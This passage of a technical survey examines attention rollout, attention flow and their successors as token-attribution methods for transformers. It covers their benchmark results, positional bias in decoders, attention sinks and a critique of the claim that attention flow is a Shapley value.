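| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.40, 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.88, 0.24 |

For rollout, the order changes at a λ of about 0.53, so the ranking depends on a number that nobody measured in the model.

Setting λ to 0.5 means assuming that attention contributes as much to each vector as the residual connection does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, checked this by measuring the lengths of the vectors. In BERT-base, the equal split implies that 49 per cent of an attention block's output at each position comes from other positions. The measured share averaged 19 per cent, mainly because the residual stream's vectors are much longer than those attention adds. It ranged from 1 to 61 per cent, and the average was 37 per cent in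 the smallest BERT and 15 per cent in BERT-large. A λ of 0.2 would be closer for BERT-base than 0.5, but no constant fits every layer and model.

### The 2020 experiments

Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with ablation on 2,000 sentences from the verb-number task. They ranked the tokens by the attention they received from the special classification token, and again by their ablation scores. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two, with attention traced back from each layer in turn:

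| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with ablation far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69 agreement with ablation, so for this model a researcher could have used it instead of computing rollout or flow.

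The first row also shows a side effect of the residual correction. With only one layer, rollout and flow both equal 0.5W + 0.5I. This halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the classification token's score for itself, so only that token can move relative to the others. Its move up the ranking must cause the whole drop from 0.69 to 0.32. The extra weight fades as layers accumulate, which may explain some of the later rise to 0.71.

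The two methods differ more clearly in their correlation with input gradients, which in the last layer was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable. They attribute this to rollout following the attention weights too strictly, given how many simplifications the graph already contains.

Results on a sentiment classifier were much weaker. For DistilBERT fine-tuned on film reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, on only 100 samples. Gradients are an imperfect reference because of saturation, so these low correlations don't prove that the attention scores are wrong, but they do show that success on verb number doesn't guarantee success on other tasks.

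Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a larger test on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They masked the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted label. A larger drop is better:

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow (their version) | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.401 |
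| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.409 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which is the opposite of the 2020 result. Flow beat raw attention on four, and IG beat flow on all five. The case for flow over raw attention is weaker when the lowest-ranked tokens are masked instead. Flow was then better on IMDB and Yelp but worse on SST-2 and AG News. (The printed Amazon figure repeats the one from the first test, so it is probably a copying error.)

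In one sentence that the verb-number model got wrong, both rollout and flow gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject. Replacing that noun with a singular one flipped the model's answer, which supports the attribution. In another sentence, which the model got right, both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to the attractor, "systems", so the scores alone would not show which noun the model had followed.

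Averaging over heads can also hide a token that changes the prediction. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, tested a sentiment classifier on "John is a good killer", which it rated 89 per cent negative. Adding a smiling emoji made it 59 per cent positive, but "killer" still had the highest flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji's flow was low. When they computed flow for each head separately, in some heads all of it went to the emoji.

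Analyzing heads separately also requires care, because each layer mixes the outputs of all the heads below it. Abnar and Zuidema therefore keep heads separate only in the layer under study and combine them in the layers beneath.

### Why decoders favour the first token

Abnar and Zuidema's experiments used only encoders. In a decoder, the causal mask biases both methods towards early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to, but they don't give a formula.

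A model with no preferences at all is enough to show the problem. Suppose that every position in a decoder divides its attention equally among the words it can see. At "cabinets", all five words get 0.2, and at "to", the first three get a third each. Rollout from "cabinets" then gives these scores:

| | the | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, λ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
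| 16 layers, λ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 16 layers, λ = 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The first position can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it stays there down to the input. Every other position sends some weight to it at every layer. With 16 layers, as in Pythia-1b, the first "the" collects nearly all the weight, even though the model doesn't attend to it especially strongly.

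Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a causal model without residual connections, the product of the attention matrices converges exponentially on the first token as layers are added, for any text, if the model's weights stay bounded. This happens because softmax never sets an attention weight to exactly zero, so each layer shifts more of the product's weight towards the first token.

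Position encodings that favour nearby words slow this down. If attention falls by a factor of e^m with each word of distance, the scores peak about t/(e^m − 1) words back after t layers. For m = 0.5, the peak is about 9 words back after 6 layers and 49 after 32.

At least part of the bias comes from the networks themselves rather than from rollout. Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from a random place in a sequence. Deeper networks favoured labels near the start more strongly, even though the training data had no such bias. A good attribution method should show this bias at its actual strength, so the residual weight matters here too.

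*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives that, under equal attention, the share of rollout that passes from the last token only through the residual stream is (1 − λ)^H after H layers. For 16 layers, this share is 0.0015 per cent when λ is 0.5 and 15 per cent when λ is 0.11. When λ is 0.11, the scores in the table are high at both ends and low in the middle.

Measured influence has a similar shape in many real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated λ for each layer of ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. With h and h′ for the vectors before and after a layer adds its attention output, their estimate is

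λ = (‖h′‖ + ‖Attention(h)‖ − ‖h‖) / 2‖h′‖

where ‖·‖ is length. This is a Shapley value for two players, the residual connection and attention, with the length of their sum as the payoff. If h has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, λ is 0.11.

They then compared rollout with the average influence of each position on the predicted word, measured by gradients. The distance between the two profiles is 0 if they match and 1 if one is concentrated entirely at the start of the text and the other at the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the distance averaged 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at 0.5, and 0.09 with the measured values. Measuring influence by blanking out tokens instead gave almost the same result. The comparison matters because, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues,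 rollout alone shows only how attention routes information inside the model, not how much a token influences the prediction.

The standard correction was hardly better than none on texts of 256 tokens. On texts of 2,048 tokens, it came close to the measured values in only three of the ten models. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions like Wu and colleagues', any fixed λ above zero still leads to collapse onto the first token if the network is deep enough.

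Their experiment, however, tests average profiles by position, and it replaces the raw attention matrices with averaged ones. In some models it also removes all word content. A measured λ corrects much of the positional bias, but the experiment doesn't show that rollout then identifies the right word in a particular sentence.

### Flow in decoders

Flow has a milder version of the same bias. In the example with equal attention, 16 layers and λ = 0.5, the flows to the five words are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A path's narrowest edge limits how much flow it can carry, however long the path is, so "cabinets" keeps its flow of 0.6 at any depth. Earlier words still get more because more routes lead to them.

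Metzger and colleagues built flow networks for decoders. Each prompt or generated token has a node at every level, and edges run only from a position to itself and later positions. The flow runs from an input token to the top-level vector that predicts the next token. For encoder-decoder models, they also connect the encoder's final level to every level of the decoder. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) had already used flow to trace a translation model's decoder back to the source words.

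To correct for position, they require every token to get a flow of c when every edge has the same capacity c. With at least two layers, the uncorrected flows for "the key to the cabinets" would be 5c, 4c, 3c, 2c and c, because each token has as many separate routes as there are positions from it to the end of the phrase. Dividing each flow by that number gives c.

The divisor printed in the paper is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens, n is the position being predicted and m is the position of the input token. The m's cancel, leaving 1 + O − n, which is the same for every input token and so can't change their relative scores.

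Even the right divisor works only for the case it was designed for. In the example with equal attention, dividing by it gives every word a score of 0.2 if the graph has no residual connections. With λ = 0.5, the first word gets 0.2 and "cabinets" gets 0.6, so the end of the phrase now scores higher. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the residual stream carries "cabinets" directly to the prediction, but how much again depends on λ.

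Metzger and colleagues found that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, whatever the input. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from Reddit's many very short messages. The causal mask is a simpler explanation, since it would produce some of this bias with any training data, and GPT-2 shows the same pattern.

Comparing one prediction with the next is more informative, because the positional bias changes little between them. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the first token had the highest flow at every step, but the flow from "profession" rose sharply when the model produced "doctor".

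## Whether attention flow is a Shapley value

Removing tokens one at a time can miss redundancy. If a model needs either of two words but not both, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value avoids this by also counting what each word adds when the other is missing, but it takes a lot of computation on long texts. Attention flow is a maximum flow, which is far quicker to compute. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flow is already a Shapley value, and recommended using it whenever possible alongside methods such as gradients.

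Their proof fails for the game it seems to describe. Two later papers make the claim true, but only by choosing a game in which any set of scores would be Shapley values.

### Tokens as players

A cooperative game has a set of players, here the tokens, and a payoff v(S) for every coalition S of players, with a payoff of zero for the empty coalition. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the payoff that meets four conditions. Three are versions of axioms from the 2017 paper on IG. The null player condition, like sensitivity (b), gives zero to a token that never changes a coalition's payoff by joining it. Additivity is part of linearity, and efficiency is completeness applied to the payoff. The fourth condition, symmetry, gives two tokens the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither.

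Efficiency is needed, along with null player, symmetry and additivity, to single out the Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that the last three are enough and mention efficiency as an extra property, but giving every token zero also satisfies those three.

The conditions determine the values for a given payoff, but they don't restrict the choice of payoff, so any list of scores is the Shapley value of some game. One such game is the additive game, in which v(S) is the sum of the scores of the tokens in S. Each token adds its own score to every coalition it joins, so its average contribution is that score.

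Two other results in the 2021 paper are therefore wrong as stated. The first is that unequal attention weights are not Shapley values for any game. The argument for it assumes that the remaining tokens take over the attention of a missing one, which is only one way to define the payoff. The second is nearly the same claim about the scores from removing one token at a time. It fails for additive games, in which removing a token always lowers the payoff by exactly that token's Shapley value.

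So it means little that some scores are Shapley values, unless there is an independent reason to care about the payoff.

### The 2021 proof

The payoff in the proof is the total flow through the attention graph. The argument goes as follows:

1. The players all come from the same layer. They could be the input tokens, for example.
2. The payoff v(S) is the total flow when it can pass only through the tokens in S.
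3. An algorithm finds one maximum flow for the whole graph. A token's outflow is the part of this flow that passes through it.
4. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one doesn't change the outflow of the others.
5. Each token therefore adds its outflow to every coalition, and its Shapley value is its outflow.

Taking all the players from a single layer prevents double counting. If a token and a node above it were both players, both would get credit for any flow that passed through one and then the other, and the values would add up to more than the total flow.

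The mistake is in step 4. Tokens without a direct connection can still compete for capacity further along.

### Two tokens and a bottleneck

Metzger and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but the layer above attends to that node with a weight of only 0.5. The node could take in 1 unit of flow, but can pass on only half a unit. The payoffs are:

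| Tokens allowed | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Token 1 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Token 1 adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Token 2 also gets 0.25.

An algorithm that computes one maximum flow for the whole graph could instead send the entire 0.5 through token 1 and nothing through token 2, which is also a maximum flow. The scores (0.5, 0) break symmetry, because the two tokens add the same amount to every coalition.

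They also undermine a use that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest for their result. If a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, they would use the null player condition to conclude that the model had already extracted all the token's information about the label. But token 2 can have zero outflow here without being a null player, since it could carry the full 0.5 by itself.

The proof can also be read another way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that the flow is "only calculated once", for the entire graph, so perhaps v(S) is the sum of the outflows that the tokens in S had in that one calculation. Blocking a token then can't affect the others, and the proof works. But this game is additive, so each token's Shapley value is its outflow in whichever maximum flow the algorithm found. If the algorithm returns (0.5, 0), those are the Shapley values.

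### The ranking can depend on the solver

The earlier two-token, two-layer example for rollout and flow has the same problem. The top position can receive up to 0.6 through position 1 and 0.4 through position 2, so the maximum joint flow from both tokens is 1. Position 1 can receive up to 0.8 from token 1 and 0.2 from token 2, and position 2 can receive up to 0.1 from token 1 and 0.9 from token 2.

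To reach the maximum flow, position 1 must pass on 0.6. At most 0.2 can come from token 2, so token 1 supplies between 0.4 and 0.6. Position 2 can take between 0 and 0.1 from token 1. Token 1's total share can therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, with token 2 supplying the rest. One solver could return (0.7, 0.3) and another (0.4, 0.6), which reverses the ranking of the two tokens.

The Shapley value for the recomputed flow has no such ambiguity. Token 1 can carry 0.7 alone, token 2 can carry 0.6 alone, and together they can carry 1. Token 1 adds 0.7 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Token 2's is 0.45.

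Rollout's scores for this example, (0.52, 0.48), are also the outflows of a maximum flow. Rollout's scores have this property in any attention graph with a single top position, because rollout never sends more along an edge than the edge's weight, and its scores add up to 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky nevertheless say that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht looked for this ambiguity in practice. They built each graph twice, once with the flow running up from the tokens and once running down to them. The total was the same, but the solver returned different flows every time. Different flows can still give the same token scores. In their small artificial example, the two solutions differ only on edges inside the graph, and the flows through the three tokens are 0.85, 0.93 and 0.93 in both. But they report that the token scores for real sentences differed every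 time.

None of this affects attention flow as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. They compute a maximum flow separately for each token and use only its size, which is the same even if several different flows reach the maximum.

### A separate flow for each token

Metzger and colleagues go back to these separate flows and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' maximum flows, so each token's Shapley value is its own maximum flow.

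They call this result trivial, and it is, because the game is additive by definition. The payoff can also exceed the total flow the graph can carry. In the bottleneck example, each token gets 0.5, although a total of only 0.5 can get through.

Separate flows still improve on the output of an arbitrary solver because they are unique and give the two tokens at the bottleneck equal scores. Both properties follow from the definition of a maximum flow, so calling the scores Shapley values adds nothing. The main reason to use a Shapley value is to divide credit between tokens that can replace each other, but this payoff scores them as if they did not compete.

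### A log barrier

Generalized Attention Flow, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's version of attention flow, uses a barrier term to make the joint flow unique. Write fₑ for the flow on edge e and uₑ for the edge's capacity. The method maximises

total flow + μ Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

where μ is a small positive number. The logarithms go to minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so they act as a barrier that keeps every flow strictly between those limits. They also make the problem strictly concave, which guarantees a single solution. As μ shrinks, the total approaches the ordinary maximum.

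In the bottleneck example, the barrier splits the flow equally, giving 0.25 to each token. This is the correct Shapley value for the recomputed flow, but the proof doesn't explain why, because it repeats the 2021 premise that blocking one token leaves the others' outflow unchanged. The premise is false here, since blocking token 1 and solving again would raise token 2's flow from about 0.25 to almost 0.5. The theorem holds only because Azarkhalili and Libbrecht define the payoff as the sum of the outflows in one fixed solution, which makes the game additive again.

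A small change to the example shows that the barrier doesn't generally give the Shapley value for the recomputed flow. Suppose the node attends to token 1 with a weight of 0.8 and to token 2 with a weight of 0.2, and can pass on only 0.2. Either token alone can supply the full 0.2, so symmetry requires equal scores, and each token has a Shapley value of 0.1. With a very small μ, the barrier instead gives about 0.12 to token 1 and 0.08 to token 2, because it keeps the flow away from the limit of the narrower edge.

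In the two-layer example, the barrier comes close to the Shapley value without matching it:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum flows | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Joint maximum flow | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 1 |
| Joint flow with a log barrier | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Shapley value for the recomputed flow | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also slightly overstate their disproof of the 2021 claim. They argue that joint flows can't be Shapley values because Shapley values are unique and joint flows are not. But if the payoff comes from one particular flow, each flow has its own game and its own unique Shapley value. The real problem, which they also mention, is that the 2021 definition doesn't specify which flow to use.

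### How Generalized Attention Flow performs

The method's benchmark results are stronger than its theoretical justification. It did worse than IG when the edge capacities were plain attention weights. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also tested two capacities based on gradients of the model's output with respect to the attention weights. One uses the gradient alone and the other multiplies it by the attention weight, and both replace negative values with zero.

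The table compares the version that multiplies weights by gradients with the best method outside the family. As in the earlier comparison with rollout, the numbers are average drops in probability, which should be large for the top-ranked tokens and small for the lowest-ranked.

| Dataset | Top masked: weight × gradient | Top masked: best rival | Lowest masked: weight × gradient | Lowest masked: best rival |
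|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.427 | 0.405 (AttCAT) | 0.084 | 0.143 (AttCAT) |
| IMDB | 0.498 | 0.371 (AttCAT) | 0.014 | 0.026 (IG) |
| Yelp | 0.429 | 0.443 (PartialLRP) | 0.121 | 0.103 (AttCAT) |
| Amazon | 0.439 | 0.434 (IG) | 0.092 | 0.113 (TransAtt) |
| AG News | 0.398 | 0.396 (DecompX) | 0.037 | 0.049 (TransAtt) |

AttCAT combines attention weights, gradients and the model's internal vectors. PartialLRP and TransAtt are based on layer-wise relevance propagation. DecompX splits each internal vector into contributions from the tokens.

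Generalized Attention Flow beats every other method tested on four of the five datasets in both tests. When the top tokens are masked, however, it leads by a large margin only on IMDB, and by 0.005 or less on Amazon and AG News. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors explain the poor result on Yelp, but they don't test this.

The weight-times-gradient version did less well on another of their measures, the classifier's F1 score after the top-ranked tokens are masked. F1 combines precision and recall, and should fall if those tokens matter. This version didn't have the lowest F1 on any dataset. On Yelp its F1 was 0.70, against 0.62 for TransAtt, and on Amazon it tied with raw attention at 0.67.

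The Shapley theorem can't explain the good results, because it applies equally to all three versions of attention flow. On IMDB, the drop from masking the top tokens was 0.313 with attention weights, 0.491 with gradients and 0.498 with their product, so nearly all of the improvement came from using gradients.

The flow algorithm may not matter much either. Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, replace it with PageRank, which scores each node by how often a random walk through the graph visits it. They also multiply attention weights by gradients. Masking the top tokens produces drops of 0.412 on SST-2, 0.380 on IMDB, 0.437 on Yelp, 0.443 on Amazon and 0.402 on AG News. PageRank is slightly ahead of Generalized Attention Flow on three datasets, slightly behind on SST-2 and far behind on IMDB. The 2026 paper's main tables omit Generalized Attention Flow, but their figures for the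 older methods are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the results should be comparable. Azarkhalili and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish which graph algorithm works best.

### What the payoff measures

Even a correct Shapley value would divide up the total flow through the attention graph, not the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but say it reflects the model's confidence.

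With a single top position, the payoff can't reflect the model's confidence, because the maximum joint flow is always exactly 1. The weights on the edges below the top position sum to 1, so the flow can't be larger, and rollout always gives a flow of this size. A model that gives "is" a probability of 0.99 therefore has the same payoff as one that gives it 0.51. If the flow runs to every top position, the total can vary (it is 2.71 out of a possible 3 in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's artificial example), but it still depends only on the attention weights.

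In the agreement example, "key" therefore gets the same flow score whether the researcher asks about "is" or "are". Swapping the parts of the final matrix that produce these two logits would reverse the model's preference without changing any attention weight, so every flow would stay the same. Gradient-based capacities depend on the choice of output, which may be why they did better in the masking tests. The resulting flow scores still add up to a total flow rather than a change in the logit gap.

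Computing the Shapley value for the recomputed flow also requires finding a maximum flow for every coalition of tokens. A researcher willing to evaluate every coalition could instead run the model on each one and get Baseline Shapley scores for the logit gap itself.

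## What attention weights leave out

Raw attention, rollout and attention flow all start from attention weights, which describe only how a head divides its attention. The rest of the model can shrink, cancel or reverse what a token contributes. Suppose a head at "cabinets" gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. In each row of this table, A's real contribution differs from what 0.9 suggests:

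| What the graph omits | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | A's value vector is (0, 0) and B's is (10, 0) | The head outputs (1, 0), all of it from B |
| Output projection | A's value vector is (0, 5), and the matrix applied next ignores the second number | A adds nothing |
| Layer normalisation | A adds (2, 2, 2, 2) to the residual stream | Normalisation subtracts each vector's mean, so the addition disappears |
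| Feed-forward block | A raises one number in the stream from 0 to 2, and the block subtracts the ReLU of that number | The number returns to 0 |
| Sign | A lowers the logit gap by 3 | A counts against "is", but its weight is still 0.9 |
| Choice of output | A raises the logits of "is" and "are" by 3 each | A contributes 3 to the logit of "is" and nothing to the gap |

Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction in layer normalisation. These models still divide each vector by its overall size, so the same addition has less effect at a position with a long vector.

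Attention weights also don't show why a head attended where it did. In IOI, the task with Mary, John and the milk, some heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. According to earlier research summarised in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), other heads detect that "John" appears twice and change the copying heads' queries, which steers them away from "John". The second "John" therefore helps produce the answer by redirecting attention, but the copying heads' attention weight on it doesn't show this.

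### Attention to a token that adds little

BERT's inputs contain a separator token, which gets very large attention weights. Researchers found that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions, and suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) scored tokens using both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. They applied the value and output matrices to each token's vector, multiplied the result by the attention weight, and used the length of the resulting vector as the token's score. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. Where a head attended to the separator more, the transformed vector tended to be shorter, so the separator contributed little.

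In BERT, a word's rarity correlated more strongly with the length of its vector (0.69) than with its attention weight (0.28), excluding special tokens, full stops and commas. A diagram of attention weights would therefore understate how much BERT discounts common words such as "the".

Scoring tokens by the length of their weighted contributions can also mislead, because contributions can cancel. If two tokens each get half of the attention and contribute 4 and −4 before weighting, each gets a score of 2, although the head's output is 0.

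### Attention sinks

Many attention heads in decoders give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token is low in the earliest layers and jumps at around layer 2, just as the vector at that position becomes very long. The sink persists even when the text is a string of random tokens.

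*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues (2023) with the usual explanation for attention sinks. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no good match still has to put its attention somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later position can see it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they stop a deep network from mixing the vectors at different positions too much. In models trained with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token always in first place, removing that token afterwards removed the sink and made the models much worse. Models trained without a BOS token used whichever token came first as the sink.

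Attention sinks make the positional bias of rollout and flow much worse. Suppose every position after the first gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and splits the rest equally among the other tokens it can see. With 16 layers and λ = 0.5, rollout assigns the first token more than 99.9 per cent of the total. With λ = 0.11, the share is still 81 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when attention is spread equally. At λ = 0.5, the first token's flow reaches its maximum of 1 after three layers. But the first token contributes nothing through attention if its value vectors are zero.

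Measuring λ therefore corrects only the balance between attention and the residual connection, and the sink still gets 90 per cent of attention's share.

A simple remedy is to leave the first token out of the ranking. Chen and colleagues put a BOS token before each sentence and applied their own attribution method. In one of the versions that start from attention weights, the correct name had the highest score in 64 per cent of IOI sentences when the BOS token was ranked and in 99 per cent when it was left out. A version that accounted for the direction of the value vectors did not need this correction. In the copying heads, the BOS token's vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the head's output, compared with 0.93 for the correct name.

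Leaving out the first token does not always remove every attention sink, because sinks can form elsewhere. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the BOS token to position 16 and found a sink there as well as at the start. In Llama-2-7B, the paper's measure of the sink at position 1 barely fell, from 0.93 to 0.92. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found other sinks later in the text, mostly in the middle layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that in models combining full-attention layers with layers restricted to a window of recent tokens, only the full-attention layers have a sink at the first position.

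Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks encode global information that affects the output. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the causal mask prevents a decoder's first token from receiving information from the rest of the text. A sink further along can receive information from the tokens before it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) warns that sinks that look the same can result from different computations, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces them in all models. Measuring what a sink contributes is therefore safer than deleting it automatically.

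### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before rollout and flow existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. One network classified a film review as negative and attended strongly to the word "waste". A very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", produced the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so presenting the attended word as the reason was misleading.

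They also compared attention with other measures of importance. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of removing each word. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the correlations were low partly because a recurrent network's vector for one word already contains information about its neighbours, as vectors in a transformer's upper layers do.

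In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest, but Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained network would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On news topics, a network forced to attend equally to every word had an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so changing the weights there proves little.

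For a fairer test, they trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This worked, but the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that saw words without context:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Film reviews (F1) | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
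| Equal | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were clearly more useful for film reviews and for detecting diabetes in hospital records, but not for classifying types of anaemia. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported failed attempts to train adversarial models to attend differently when answering questions and when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

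The reply weakens the argument from alternative weights but doesn't show that attention is faithful. Weights that help a second network find informative words may still not accurately reflect how the first network used those words.

Different attention weights can also give the same head output. For example, if a head's value vectors contain just one number and three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. Brunner and colleagues showed that this happens whenever a text is long enough relative to the size of a head's value vectors. In Pythia-1b, where those vectors have 256 numbers, alternative weights exist for any position that can attend to at least 258 tokens.

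Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the model's queries and keys may never produce the alternative weights. Abnar and Zuidema suggest building the attention graph from what Brunner and colleagues call effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. But effective attention can be negative, so it can't be used directly as a capacity in a flow network.

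The dispute over raw attention weights is now mostly of historical interest. Ferrando and colleagues say the weights are generally considered unfaithful, and most research now tries to restore what they omit. How much is lost by using them anyway varies by model and test.

### What the successors restore

Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of each weighted vector, which accounts for the value vectors and the output projection. Their 2021 method also includes the residual connection and layer normalisation, and they used it to show how little of each vector in BERT comes from other positions. Ferrando and colleagues refine this further by scoring each token by how close its vector is to the attention block's total output, so a vector that the others cancel no longer scores highly just because it is long. Many of these methods still use rollout to combine the layers.

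DecompX carries each token's part of every vector through all the layers instead of using rollout. It uses a linear approximation for the feed-forward blocks. At the end, it can project each part onto the logit of "is" or "are", so the scores can be positive or negative and refer to a specific output.

The information flow routes method starts from the prediction and traces the strongest contributions backwards through the network. Chen and colleagues point out two limitations. The scores have no sign, so a component that suppresses an answer looks the same as one that promotes it, and the method follows only the value vectors.

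Methods that follow only the values have to hold the attention weights fixed. This makes an attention block linear, so the tokens' contributions add up exactly, but it also hides any influence on the weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) state this trade-off explicitly in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace a model's feed-forward blocks with more interpretable features, then draw an attribution graph of how the features affect one another and the output. They freeze the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation.

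In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their attribution graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

Other methods do trace credit through queries and keys. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, applies a half rule to the product of a query and a key, giving each half of the credit. Chen and colleagues' UNPACK can divide credit equally among queries, keys and values. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) start with the direction that raises a chosen logit and trace it backwards through the model. LTP gives half of a head's credit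 to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys.

| Method | Includes feed-forward blocks | Signed scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-weighted attention | No | No | Frozen |
| Information flow routes | Yes | No | Frozen |
| DecompX | Yes | Yes | Frozen |
| Attribution graphs | Yes, through replacement features | Yes | Frozen |
| AttnLRP, UNPACK and LTP | Yes | Yes | Traced to queries and keys |
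| IG | Yes | Yes | Recomputed along the path |

Tracing queries and keys made a large difference on IOI. When UNPACK traced only the keys, "Mary" scored higher than the first "John" in 55 to 78 per cent of sentences, depending on the version. When it traced queries, keys and values, the figure was 99 per cent in every version. However, Chen and colleagues tested only this task, in which redirecting attention is known to matter.

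The difference can also be small. CP-LRP is another form of relevance propagation, but it holds the attention weights fixed. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared it with AttnLRP on 60 language model mistakes and found that they performed about equally well.

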